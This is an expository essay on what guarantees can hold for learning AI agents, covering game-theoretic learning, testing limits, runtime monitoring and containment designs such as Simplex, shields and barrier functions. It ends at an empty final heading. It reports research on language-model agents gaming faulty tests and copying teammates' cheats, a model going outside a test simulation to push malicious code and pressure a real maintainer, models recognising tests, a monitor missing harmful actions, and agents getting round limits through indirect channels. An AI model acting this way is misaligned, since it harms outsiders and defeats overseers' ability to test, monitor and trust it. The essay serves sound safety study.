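When several agents learn at once, each adapts to others that are also changing. Game theorists have studied this for decades, usually by asking whether the learners reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time.

Suppose two programs play this game, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Each program continuously adjusts its three probabilities, and the growth rate of each probability equals that option's expected payoff minus the program's average payoff. The payoffs of a program's three options add up to zero, because every opposing move beats one option, loses to another and ties with the third. The growth rates of its three probabilities therefore add up to −3 times its average payoff. One program gains what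 the other loses, so all six growth rates add up to zero, and the product of the six probabilities never changes.

At the equilibrium this product is (1/3)⁶, or 1/729, its largest possible value. If each program starts by choosing rock half the time and each other option a quarter of the time, the product is 1/1024 and stays there, so the programs can never reach the equilibrium. Like the frictionless ball in the bowl, they stay near it but never come to rest.

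Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found in 2002 that the motion can even be chaotic in a version of the game where ties also benefit one player at the other's expense. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) recounts that the path of learning may be simple or complex, depending on where the players start. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* points out that this chaos does not worsen the players' average results. It also describes a more worrying kind of chaos, in which agents with closely aligned interests learn in fixed steps, never coordinate, and use a common resource inefficiently. Their average results are worse than at equilibrium.

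*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) found that people do not settle either. When volunteers played repeatedly against randomly chosen partners, the group's choices kept cycling.

Players who learn as they play are less likely to settle on fixed strategies in larger games. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) studied two players learning games with randomly generated payoffs. Their strategies settled under some conditions but cycled or became chaotic under others. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that in games with very many possible actions, the range of conditions under which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Random payoffs are a poor model of a company's agents, however, because the agents' designers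 choose what to reward and can choose rewards that make coordination easier.

Some results don't depend on a particular way of learning. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied uncoupled learning, in which players react to their own payoffs and to one another's choices but not to one another's payoffs. They proved that no smooth, deterministic rule of this kind leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Milionis and colleagues proved in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) that for some games, every continuous rule has some long-run behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium, even if the players know one another's payoffs. A follow-up, *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), conjectures that even where suitable rules exist, players could not easily compute them for every game unless a class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be hard is in fact easy.

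These theorems show that designers cannot count on learning agents to reach a Nash equilibrium, but such an equilibrium is not always desirable. For example, two factories that dump waste in the river they share are at a Nash equilibrium if neither gains by stopping alone, yet someone who owned both would want both to stop.

### What holds on average

A more positive theorem for designers applies when every player uses a method, such as Hedge, whose regret per round falls towards zero. The record of their joint choices then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would have done better on average by committing beforehand to one fixed option. The proof is short because a player's low regret already means that no fixed option would have done much better for that player. If two programs use Hedge in rock-paper-scissors for 10,000 rounds, with losses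 measured from 0 to 1, neither can have a regret above about 74, or 0.0074 a round.

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average choices also approach a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the players' choices may cycle without settling, even as the overall share of each move approaches a third. The theorem holds even if the individual choices are chaotic.

The theorem does not guarantee good results. Suppose two agents each choose one of two servers, and both lose an hour if they choose the same one. If they choose at random, they clash half the time. Neither would do better by always choosing one particular server, since the other agent would still choose it half the time, so the pattern meets the definition. The theorem allows this to continue forever, although the agents could avoid every clash by using different servers. It also does not protect an owner who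 cares more about the worst hour of the year than the average one.

### Cheating that spreads

Programs in game theory usually adjust a few probabilities, whereas agents built on language models read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on how reading other agents' work affects cheating, with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

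Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Its instructions were not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could report the problem or submit correct code that failed the test. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, each agent could open a file with its teammates' earlier submissions, usually marked as accepted or rejected. The figures below are for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and come from several experiments with somewhat different set-ups.

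| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

The agents also responded to the rule for accepting work before anyone had broken it. In the first round of one experiment, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of the 68 agents who worked alone with that sentence cheated, compared with four of the 68 who worked in teams without it. This is similar to the problem Lucas described, because someone who had measured the agents' honesty without the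 sentence would have badly misjudged how they behaved with it, even though the sentence appeared only to describe how the system worked.

To test whether cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours with nothing to show whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were designed to be honest. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating at the end.

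The experiments with labels are better evidence of cause than the comparison between neighbours. In several of them, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only what the file said about it, so the wording must have caused the difference. In the networks, chance and earlier copying decided who had a cheating neighbour, and other things also influenced the agents. In a separate experiment, for example, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty file. The spread also depended on the task, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the same networks.

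Vaid favors the explanation that agents take an accepted cheat as permission. They may instead be learning from the cheat a method that works, which would explain why some copied even rejected cheats. Better labels would deal with the first cause, but an owner could deal with the second only by removing the cheat from the shared file, which Vaid did not test.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved quite differently. It never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It evidently understood what was wrong with the test, so it probably could have copied the cheat. Every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly, and Vaid supplied the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often cheating would start in an ordinary company, but they show how quickly some agents will take it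 up once it has started.

### From one agent to many

Some researchers now apply to AI the idea that a system's parts may not explain the whole. De Domenico (2026) argues in *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction* that understanding how agents interact will matter as much as improving what each can do alone. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, that developers focus too much on what individual models can do. Vaid's results support both arguments, since a model with unchanged weights went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating when the work of others changed.

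Such a science can build on the mathematics of stability, which already covers interaction. Suppose a second team also has a program that forecasts repair times, like the one described earlier. A repair takes 10 hours, plus 0.5 times the team's own forecast, plus 0.7 times the other team's, because programmers compare deadlines. If the other team's forecast stays fixed, retraining makes either program's forecast converge. If the developers retrain both programs, starting from equal forecasts, each forecast follows the rule θ(t+1) = 10 + 1.2θ(t) and grows without bound. Testing each program separately would not reveal this problem, but an engineer who knew both influences could predict it, because 0.5 and 0.7 add up to more than 1.

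Groups can also be more predictable than their members. *Physics of Agents* (2026) simulated around 10,000 communities of language-model agents that discussed a question and repeatedly revised their opinions. The communities usually began with weakly held views, and interaction consistently made those views firmer and the group more orderly. An observer might therefore be able to predict which way a community will move without being able to predict any one message. Firmer opinions are not necessarily more accurate, so an owner who takes agreement among agents as a sign that they are right may be misled.

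Only some properties of individual agents carry over to a group. If each agent has low regret, the group's average play meets a known condition. Stability carries over only if the agents' influence on one another is weak enough. Some agents that were honest on their own copied their teammates' cheats in a group. An agent that never copies cheats will not pass them on, so a network with enough such agents might stop cheating from spreading, much as immune people can stop an epidemic, but nobody has measured how many it would take.

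Interaction between agents affects the copying step of the classical engineering process, even if the agents do not learn. Thermostats in separate homes interact only occasionally. After a power cut, for example, electric heaters all over a town switch on together and can overload the supply again. Copies of the repair agent that share a code repository, however, interact all day. Even if each copy is identical to the agent that engineers tested, the group may do something that the tested agent hardly ever did when working alone.

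## What tests can guarantee about an agent that changes

A company that runs several copies of the repair agent has reason to doubt its testers' findings, because the copies influence one another and each copy changes as its notes accumulate. It still wants a performance guarantee, which engineers usually get by counting failures. Such a guarantee means that behaviour will stay within a stated bound, with a stated probability, under stated assumptions.

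### From clean trials to a failure rate

Suppose the agent carries out n trial repairs and none of them breaks anything. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, a tester can therefore have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The 95% describes the method: an agent that fails in 1% of its repairs or more would get through 300 trials without a failure at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular agent is good, which also depends on how good such agents usually are.

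One failure in the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and supporting a bound of 1% then takes about 470 trials in total. If the developers repair the fault that the failure revealed, they have a new agent and must start the trials again.

The rule depends on four assumptions, which a thermostat satisfies well enough. The deployed agent must be the same as the one tested, and it must face the same conditions. The trials must be independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. The agent must also not behave differently because someone is testing it.

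### Failures too rare to test for

Testing cannot establish very low failure rates, even for a system that never changes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Their developers would replace the software many times during those years, and strictly speaking, each replacement would restart the count.

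Ricky Butler and George Finelli had reached a similar conclusion in 1993 about software that lives depend on, such as flight control. If the requirement is one failure in a billion hours, testers need three billion hours without a failure. That is 342,000 years for one copy, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running side by side.

Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote among their outputs decides the result. If two versions fail independently, each once in 10,000 runs, they fail together once in 100 million. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and showing that the versions fail independently at such low rates takes as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save.

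Counting failures can therefore support a claimed failure rate of one in a hundred or one in a thousand, but not one in a billion. At 20 repairs a day, the company would need 15 days to support the first claim and 150 days, about five months, to support the second.

### How each assumption fails

The repair agent stops being the same agent for testing purposes whenever it writes a note that changes its behaviour. Suppose its behaviour shifts noticeably after every 100 jobs. Each version then does at most 100 jobs, so even a perfect record supports only a 3% upper bound on that version's failure rate. A tester can run as many trials of one version as resources allow by copying the agent with all its notes and giving each copy a single job, but the working agent may have changed before the tests are finished.

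Part of the rule survives these changes. Let pᵢ be the chance that job i fails, given everything that has happened up to then. If these chances vary, the probability of a clean record is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≤ e^−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

so a clean record is unlikely if the chances add up to more than 3. The tester can still have 95% confidence that they averaged less than 3/n over those n jobs, and this holds even if each chance depends on how the earlier jobs went. An agent that learned the whole time can thus have a guarantee, but only for work it has already done. Extending it to future work requires a limit on how fast the agent changes. If the failure rate could rise by no more than a tenth of a percentage point a week, a bound of 1% would become 2% after ten weeks. Nobody knows such a limit for an agent built on a language model.

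Changed conditions can weaken a guarantee even faster. If a tenth of next month's jobs are of a kind the trials did not include, the agent might fail at all of them. The trials then support only a 10.9% upper bound on the failure rate, with 10 points from the untested tenth and 0.9 from the rest.

Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose the tester makes ten variants of each of 30 real faults, and the agent either succeeds on all ten variants of a fault or fails on all ten. The 300 trials then provide only as much information as 30, so the bound is about 10%. Memory also makes trials dependent, because notes from one trial can help or mislead the agent in the next. The tester can erase the notes between trials, but the company intends to use the agent with its notes.

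If the agent can tell when someone is testing it, the loss may be just as large. Suppose it recognises nine trials in ten and never fails in those. Only 30 of the 300 trials then measure how it behaves when it does not detect a test, so the bound is again about 10%. Unlike the tester who made the variants, this tester cannot count the useful trials by looking at the list of jobs.

### What military testers take for granted

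Armed forces are already buying agents on the promise of rigorous testing. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which agents search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Two months later, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing test methods could support such promises in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and identified eight assumptions that the practices make about the system being tested. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

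| What testers assume | Why the assumption weakens for agents |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one test can stand for many | Agents devise actions as they work, and similar-looking actions can have very different effects |
| Testers can specify the inputs beforehand | Agents choose what to look up, and retrieved text may act as an instruction |
| The connected tools and systems are fixed | The set can grow after certification |
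| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small variations build up |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | Agents reorder their priorities as the situation develops |
| Parts behave in the whole as they did alone | Agents send one another text that no tester has seen |
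| A human supervisor can understand the system and step in | Agents are opaque, change over time and leave little time to react |

One of their imagined cases shows how test results can become outdated without anyone noticing. An agent keeps a naval group's picture of nearby ships up to date from one watch to the next. It gives each new officer its own inferences mixed in with the observations, and those inferences also influence what it does next. None of these inferences existed when the testers certified the agent. But because nobody has changed the software, current practice does not call for a new test.

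Richard and colleagues recommend that testers replace broad claims about a whole system with narrower ones that evidence can support. For instance, testers would certify an agent for one role under declared conditions, much as developers of self-driving cars specify the weather, roads and speeds a car can handle. Richard and colleagues concede that this is harder in war, where an adversary tries to change the conditions.

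Testers would judge the agent's actions as well as its result, so an agent that reached the right answer through a forbidden action would fail. Language models can help grade records of those actions, but rewording the grading instructions can change the grades. Richard and colleagues therefore consider these models better suited to exploration than to certification. They also want software to check the most consequential actions against formal rules before the agent carries them out.

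To detect change, testers would first run the agent repeatedly from the same starting memory to measure how much its behaviour normally varies. They could then keep a frozen copy of the certified agent, give it a sample of the working agent's jobs and compare the two. Any difference beyond the normal variation must come from something the working agent has accumulated. Testers can look for the cause by altering one stored memory at a time. The frozen copy is probably the most useful of these proposals for the repair agent, because it separates changes in the agent from changes in the jobs. Someone still has to decide whether the agent has got better or worse.

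For groups of agents, the paper recommends testing the assembled system and reopening its certification whenever a member changes. It cites a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which a malicious user got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two models, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time.

Richard and colleagues infer their case against the eight assumptions mostly from how agents work and how the documents describe testing. They ran no experiments, and many of the methods they recommend are new and untried in military settings. They also leave the assumption about human supervisors for later research, although the promises of human oversight depend on it. They use "stability" more loosely than Lyapunov did, to mean that the system stays as it was when tested. The self-tuning autopilot is not stable in this sense, even though its error provably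 vanishes.

### When the agent recognises the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has provided some of the best evidence on whether agents behave the same way in tests and outside them. In July 2026 its staff asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model went outside the simulation and tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, using fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, so this count does not show how often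 the model would do this in ordinary use.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation. They started from a summary of the model's work up to the attack, edited it, and let the model continue while another program supplied realistic responses. The edits inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In separate runs, they asked the model about the situation instead of letting it continue.

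The added evidence changed Mythos 5's answers but did not stop it from attacking. With about four edits, it began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 it still attacked in all 25 runs. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three runs out of 25. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Even so, an owner who asks an agent about its limits has not tested whether it will respect them.

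To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 other simulated cybersecurity tasks, repeating each task two to five times.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
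| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5.5's 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 tasks. If the runs were independent, the 3/n rule would give a bound of 1%. If attempts at the same task tend to go the same way, the record is closer to 100 trials and the bound is closer to 3%.

A more serious problem is that the newer Anthropic models suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of the runs whose reasoning the researchers analysed. The researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising such tests. GPT-5.5 had a clean record, but when it stopped short of an attack it mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

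The result for GPT-6 Astra may instead overstate how badly the model would behave. In 89% of its runs, it said that the responses it received were fabricated, so it may have done things that it would not do to a real person. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says that nothing around it is real. This is sensible because a model that harms people whenever it wrongly believes they are simulated is still dangerous. A test that finds no bad behaviour is weaker evidence if the model knew what the testers were looking for.

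An owner, unlike a laboratory, can pick some of the agent's ordinary jobs at random and examine them closely before their results take effect. Since these jobs are part of the normal work, the agent has no separate test to recognise.

### Keeping the average error on target

Some guarantees are designed for changing conditions. One comes from conformal prediction, a method for putting a margin of error on any forecast. Suppose a program forecasts how long each repair will take, and a manager has a list of its errors, in hours, on the last 99 repairs. She uses the 90th smallest error as the margin for the next forecast. If the next repair is like the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the margin.

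If repairs become less predictable, the margin will be too narrow. Gibbs and Candès, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), deal with this by adjusting the margin after every result:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target error rate and α(t) is the level used to set the margin in round t. A lower level gives a wider margin. The number err(t) is 1 if the true value falls outside the margin and 0 if it falls inside, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001, so the level holds steady when one miss occurs for every nine hits.

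The proof needs only addition. If the level falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite and the next forecast cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the method gives no range at all, which counts as a miss. The level thus always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the average error differs from the target by (α(1) − α(T+1))/(γT), and so

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(γT)

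With a starting level of 0.1, a step of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is 0.91/100, or 0.0091. So between 9.09% and 10.91% of the forecasts will miss, even if an adversary chooses how long the repairs take.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it covers only the average over the whole stream of data. Misses can come in clusters. Starting from a level of 0.1, the program can miss twelve times in a row before the margin becomes infinite. Useless forecasts can also satisfy the bound, such as an infinite margin nine times and an empty range the tenth. A larger step tightens the bound, to 0.001 for a step of 0.1, but a single miss would then cut the level from 0.1 to 0.01, and the margins would swing wildly. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022),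 Gibbs and Candès tune the step as the data arrive and limit regret over every stretch of a chosen length instead of only over the whole record.

An owner could apply the same idea to the agent's patches, which better margins on forecasts don't make any safer. Suppose a program scores each patch for risk from 0 to 1. Staff review the patches that score at or above a cutoff, and the rest go straight into the company's code. After each job the cutoff moves by γ(0.01 − err), where err is 1 if an unreviewed patch broke something and 0 otherwise. Failures lower the cutoff, and once it reaches zero, staff review every patch. With γ = 0.01 and a starting cutoff of 0.1, unreviewed patches can break something in at most 1.11% of 10,000 jobs, no matter how the agent changes or how poor the risk scores are.

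This guarantee can take a lot of staff time, since staff would have to review nearly every patch from a bad enough agent. It also requires the company to notice each failure before the next job. If damage takes a month to appear, a month of bad patches can get through before the cutoff drops. And because the rule counts every failure as 1, a misspelt label and a deleted database lower the cutoff by the same amount.

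### Approving changes before they happen

Medical regulators must act before failures occur. Under a law passed in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. It can then release changes that follow the plan without submitting a new application.

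For a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new makes of scanner. The new version could replace the old one only if it found at least as many strokes in a reserved set of scans and raised no more false alarms. Detecting tumours as well would be a new use, so it would need a new application.

The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. An August 2024 draft covers medical devices more generally, and Richard and colleagues cite that draft as a possible model for military agents.

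The repair agent's owner could adopt a similar plan by holding new notes in a queue and releasing them once a month, after testing the agent with them. The agent would then have twelve fixed versions a year instead of changing all the time, and the 3/n rule would apply to each version. But the company would have to wait up to a month to benefit from anything the agent learned.

More releases also give bad versions more chances to pass. If every version failed in 1% of its jobs, each would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and the chance that at least one of the twelve did so would be about 46%. To keep the risk for the whole year at 5%, the company needs about 550 trials without a failure for each version. It also needs new trial jobs every month, because if developers keep the notes that helped the agent pass last month's trials, the agent will do better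 on those trials than on ordinary work.

### The terms of a guarantee

Minai's warning that factory tests will not guarantee future behaviour is correct if the tests are meant to apply indefinitely. A guarantee for a changing agent has to include the conditions under which it ends. For one monthly version of the repair agent, those conditions might be as follows.

| Term | What it must settle | Example |
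|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which agent, which jobs and which surroundings | The version with the notes released on 1 March, working alone on faults in the billing software |
| Duration | When the evidence expires | After 300 jobs or on 31 March, and at once if anyone changes the model, notes or tools |
| Monitoring | Who measures what, and how often | An engineer checks the effects of every patch and counts the failures after 300 jobs |
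| Grounds for withdrawal | Which result ends the guarantee, and what happens then | After seven failures, staff return to reviewing every patch |

The bound would be that fewer than 1% of jobs break something, with 95% confidence. The limit of seven failures is a compromise, because with a lower limit the company would withdraw more bad agents but also more good ones. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 3% chance of reaching the limit in 300 jobs, so false alarms would be rare. If the rate has risen to 3%, the chance is about 80%. The company would therefore keep using an agent that fails three times as often as promised for the full period about one time in five.

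Monitoring is useful only to the extent that the quantity it measures reflects the one designers care about. In *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems*, Shaw (2025) argues that designers of adaptive systems should have to state how closely the two match. They should also show that the target is achievable, that corrections move the system towards it, and that the corrections keep working despite disturbances. Shaw adds that engineers can give complete guarantees for feedback only where the relations are simple. The review cutoff is such a case because it controls a single number. Reviewing every patch is certain to lower that number, but no comparable correction is certain to improve an agent's judgement.

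Monitoring only the agent's own account of its reasons is unreliable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in a similar incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 was doing because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A count of broken patches does not depend on the agent's explanation.

Richard and colleagues would also make a particular person or body responsible for the remaining uncertainty. That person or body needs the authority to withdraw the agent and a way for the company to carry on without it, or the company will discuss the seventh failure and keep using the agent.

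These terms suit failures that the company can tolerate while it counts them, but not the deletion of a customer's only copy of some data, because the data are gone by the time monitoring detects the first failure.

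## Guarantees from limits placed around an agent

If the company cannot tolerate a single deletion, it has to make deletion impossible before the agent starts work. It can do this without predicting what the agent will do. If the agent's database account allows reading but not deleting, the agent cannot delete anything through that account, whatever its notes contain. Engineers have long placed limits like this around parts they could not verify.

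### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. It pairs a controller that performs well but is too complicated to verify with one that is simple enough to verify and handles only the critical requirements. A decision module normally uses the complex controller and switches to the simple one when danger approaches. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and an older one based on the 747's.

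The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety constraint, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car heading towards a wall one metre away at 20 metres per second is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car can't stop in time.

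Suppose the simple controller brakes, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the decision module checks only twice a second, and the complex controller could accelerate by 2 metres per second every second, the car could travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 44.1 metres to stop, so at 20 metres per second the module must brake if the wall is less than about 55 metres away.

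This calculation depends on the brakes and the engine but not on how the complex controller makes its choices, so the 55 metres still hold if that controller keeps learning or the manufacturer replaces it. *S3A* (2012) points out that Simplex allows safe upgrades of the complex controller, and reports its use in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. For many machines, engineers find the recoverable states by Lyapunov's method. They look for a quantity that never rises under the simple controller, and a region that the machine could leave only if that quantity rose. The machine therefore stays in that region while the simple controller is in charge.

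The unpredictable part of a system can be a person. Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, takes over from the pilot if a crash is imminent. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), its safety controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. Its designers needed to predict only what the aircraft could do, so they did not need a model of the pilot's behaviour.

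*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module work correctly. Even then, it can fail if an assumption is wrong. For example, on an icy road where the brakes are half as strong, the car needs 80 metres to stop, so switching to the simple controller at 55 metres is too late.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose backup controller does not need to be verified in advance. The system checks proposed commands as it runs, and keeps a sequence of commands already found safe to use if the next proposal fails the check. In one case study, this provably prevented collisions among F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

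Foo also gives an example from ordinary software. A company has a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow, verified one. It runs the fast program first and passes the result to the slow one. If a million entries are already in order, the slow program needs only one pass of about a million comparisons, instead of up to half a trillion. It will also correct any mistake in the order. But if the fast program has lost an entry, the slow one will sort the remaining 999,999 correctly without detecting the loss.

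### Shields for agents that learn

An agent that learns by trial and error will try bad actions unless something stops it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a shield, a program that works out beforehand which actions are still safe in each situation, to block the bad ones.

Their example is an agent that learns to run a hot-water tank using little energy, without knowing how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, and the household uses up to one litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds could add six litres. Once the valve is open, the shield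 keeps it open until the tank holds at least four litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could remove three.

An algorithm finds these limits by treating the problem as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst move that a rough model of the tank allows. This game has 602 states. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still avoid losing afterwards. Because it forbids only actions that could lead to a violation under the model, the agent can look for savings among all the others.

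One version of the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Another lets the agent choose and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. An agent trained with the second version may never learn to avoid unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the tank model. If the pipe can deliver three litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can cause a flood. Under Alshiekh and colleagues' proof, this counts as an error in the model, not in the shield.

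*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that builds the model automatically. The paper demonstrates it in small grid worlds, where an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava or avoids a pursuer. The software can model these worlds because each one is a program whose rules it can read, but nobody has such a program for a company's customers.

### A barrier in numbers

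A control barrier function, h, measures how much room remains before a limit. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. For a system that moves in steps, the rule is

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x(t))

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining room that one step may use up. Lyapunov's method shows that a system stays near a target. A barrier only keeps the system from crossing a line, so an agent can do whatever it likes on the safe side. Eslami and Yu mention barrier functions among the safety certificates that researchers have built into reinforcement learning.

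Suppose an agent buys shares for a firm that wants to keep its exposure, the total value of what it holds, below 100 (in thousands of pounds). Exposure is now 60, so the room left is h = 100 − 60 = 40. With γ = 1/4, each purchase may use at most a quarter of the remaining room, so the agent may first add 10, then 7.5, then 5.625. If it always buys as much as it can, the room after n steps is 40 × (3/4)ⁿ, which shrinks but never reaches zero. After ten steps, exposure is about 97.75.

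A short program between the agent and the exchange can enforce this by reducing any order that exceeds the permitted size. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's weights, notes or goals, so it holds whatever the agent has learned. A plain cap of 100 would also work in this simple case, but the gradual rule gives the firm's staff several steps' notice that the agent is heading for the limit.

But share prices also move when the agent does nothing. If they rise by 5% when exposure is 97.75, exposure becomes 102.6. The firm can allow for this by assuming a largest possible rise. If prices never rise by more than 5% in a step, holdings of at most 95.2 after each trade are safe, as long as the program can sell shares whenever a rise takes them above that level. A rise of 8% would still break the limit, and so could two smaller rises while trading was suspended.

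An agent can also cause harm without changing the measured quantity. It might sell a contract that brings in 1 today but obliges the firm to pay 500 if a certain share price doubles. If exposure counts only the value of the firm's holdings, the contract barely affects it. Similarly, the verified program in the sorting example misses the lost entry because it checks the order of the entries but not their number.

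The third weakness is that the program checks only the orders that pass through it. An agent with an email account could ask a colleague to buy the shares. The repair agent could similarly get around its read-only account by writing a patch that deletes records when the billing program, which has permission to delete them, runs it. It could also do this by accident, through an ordinary bug. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that agents have broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. An owner therefore has to list the channels an agent may use and close all the others, including indirect ones.

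### Guaranteed safe AI

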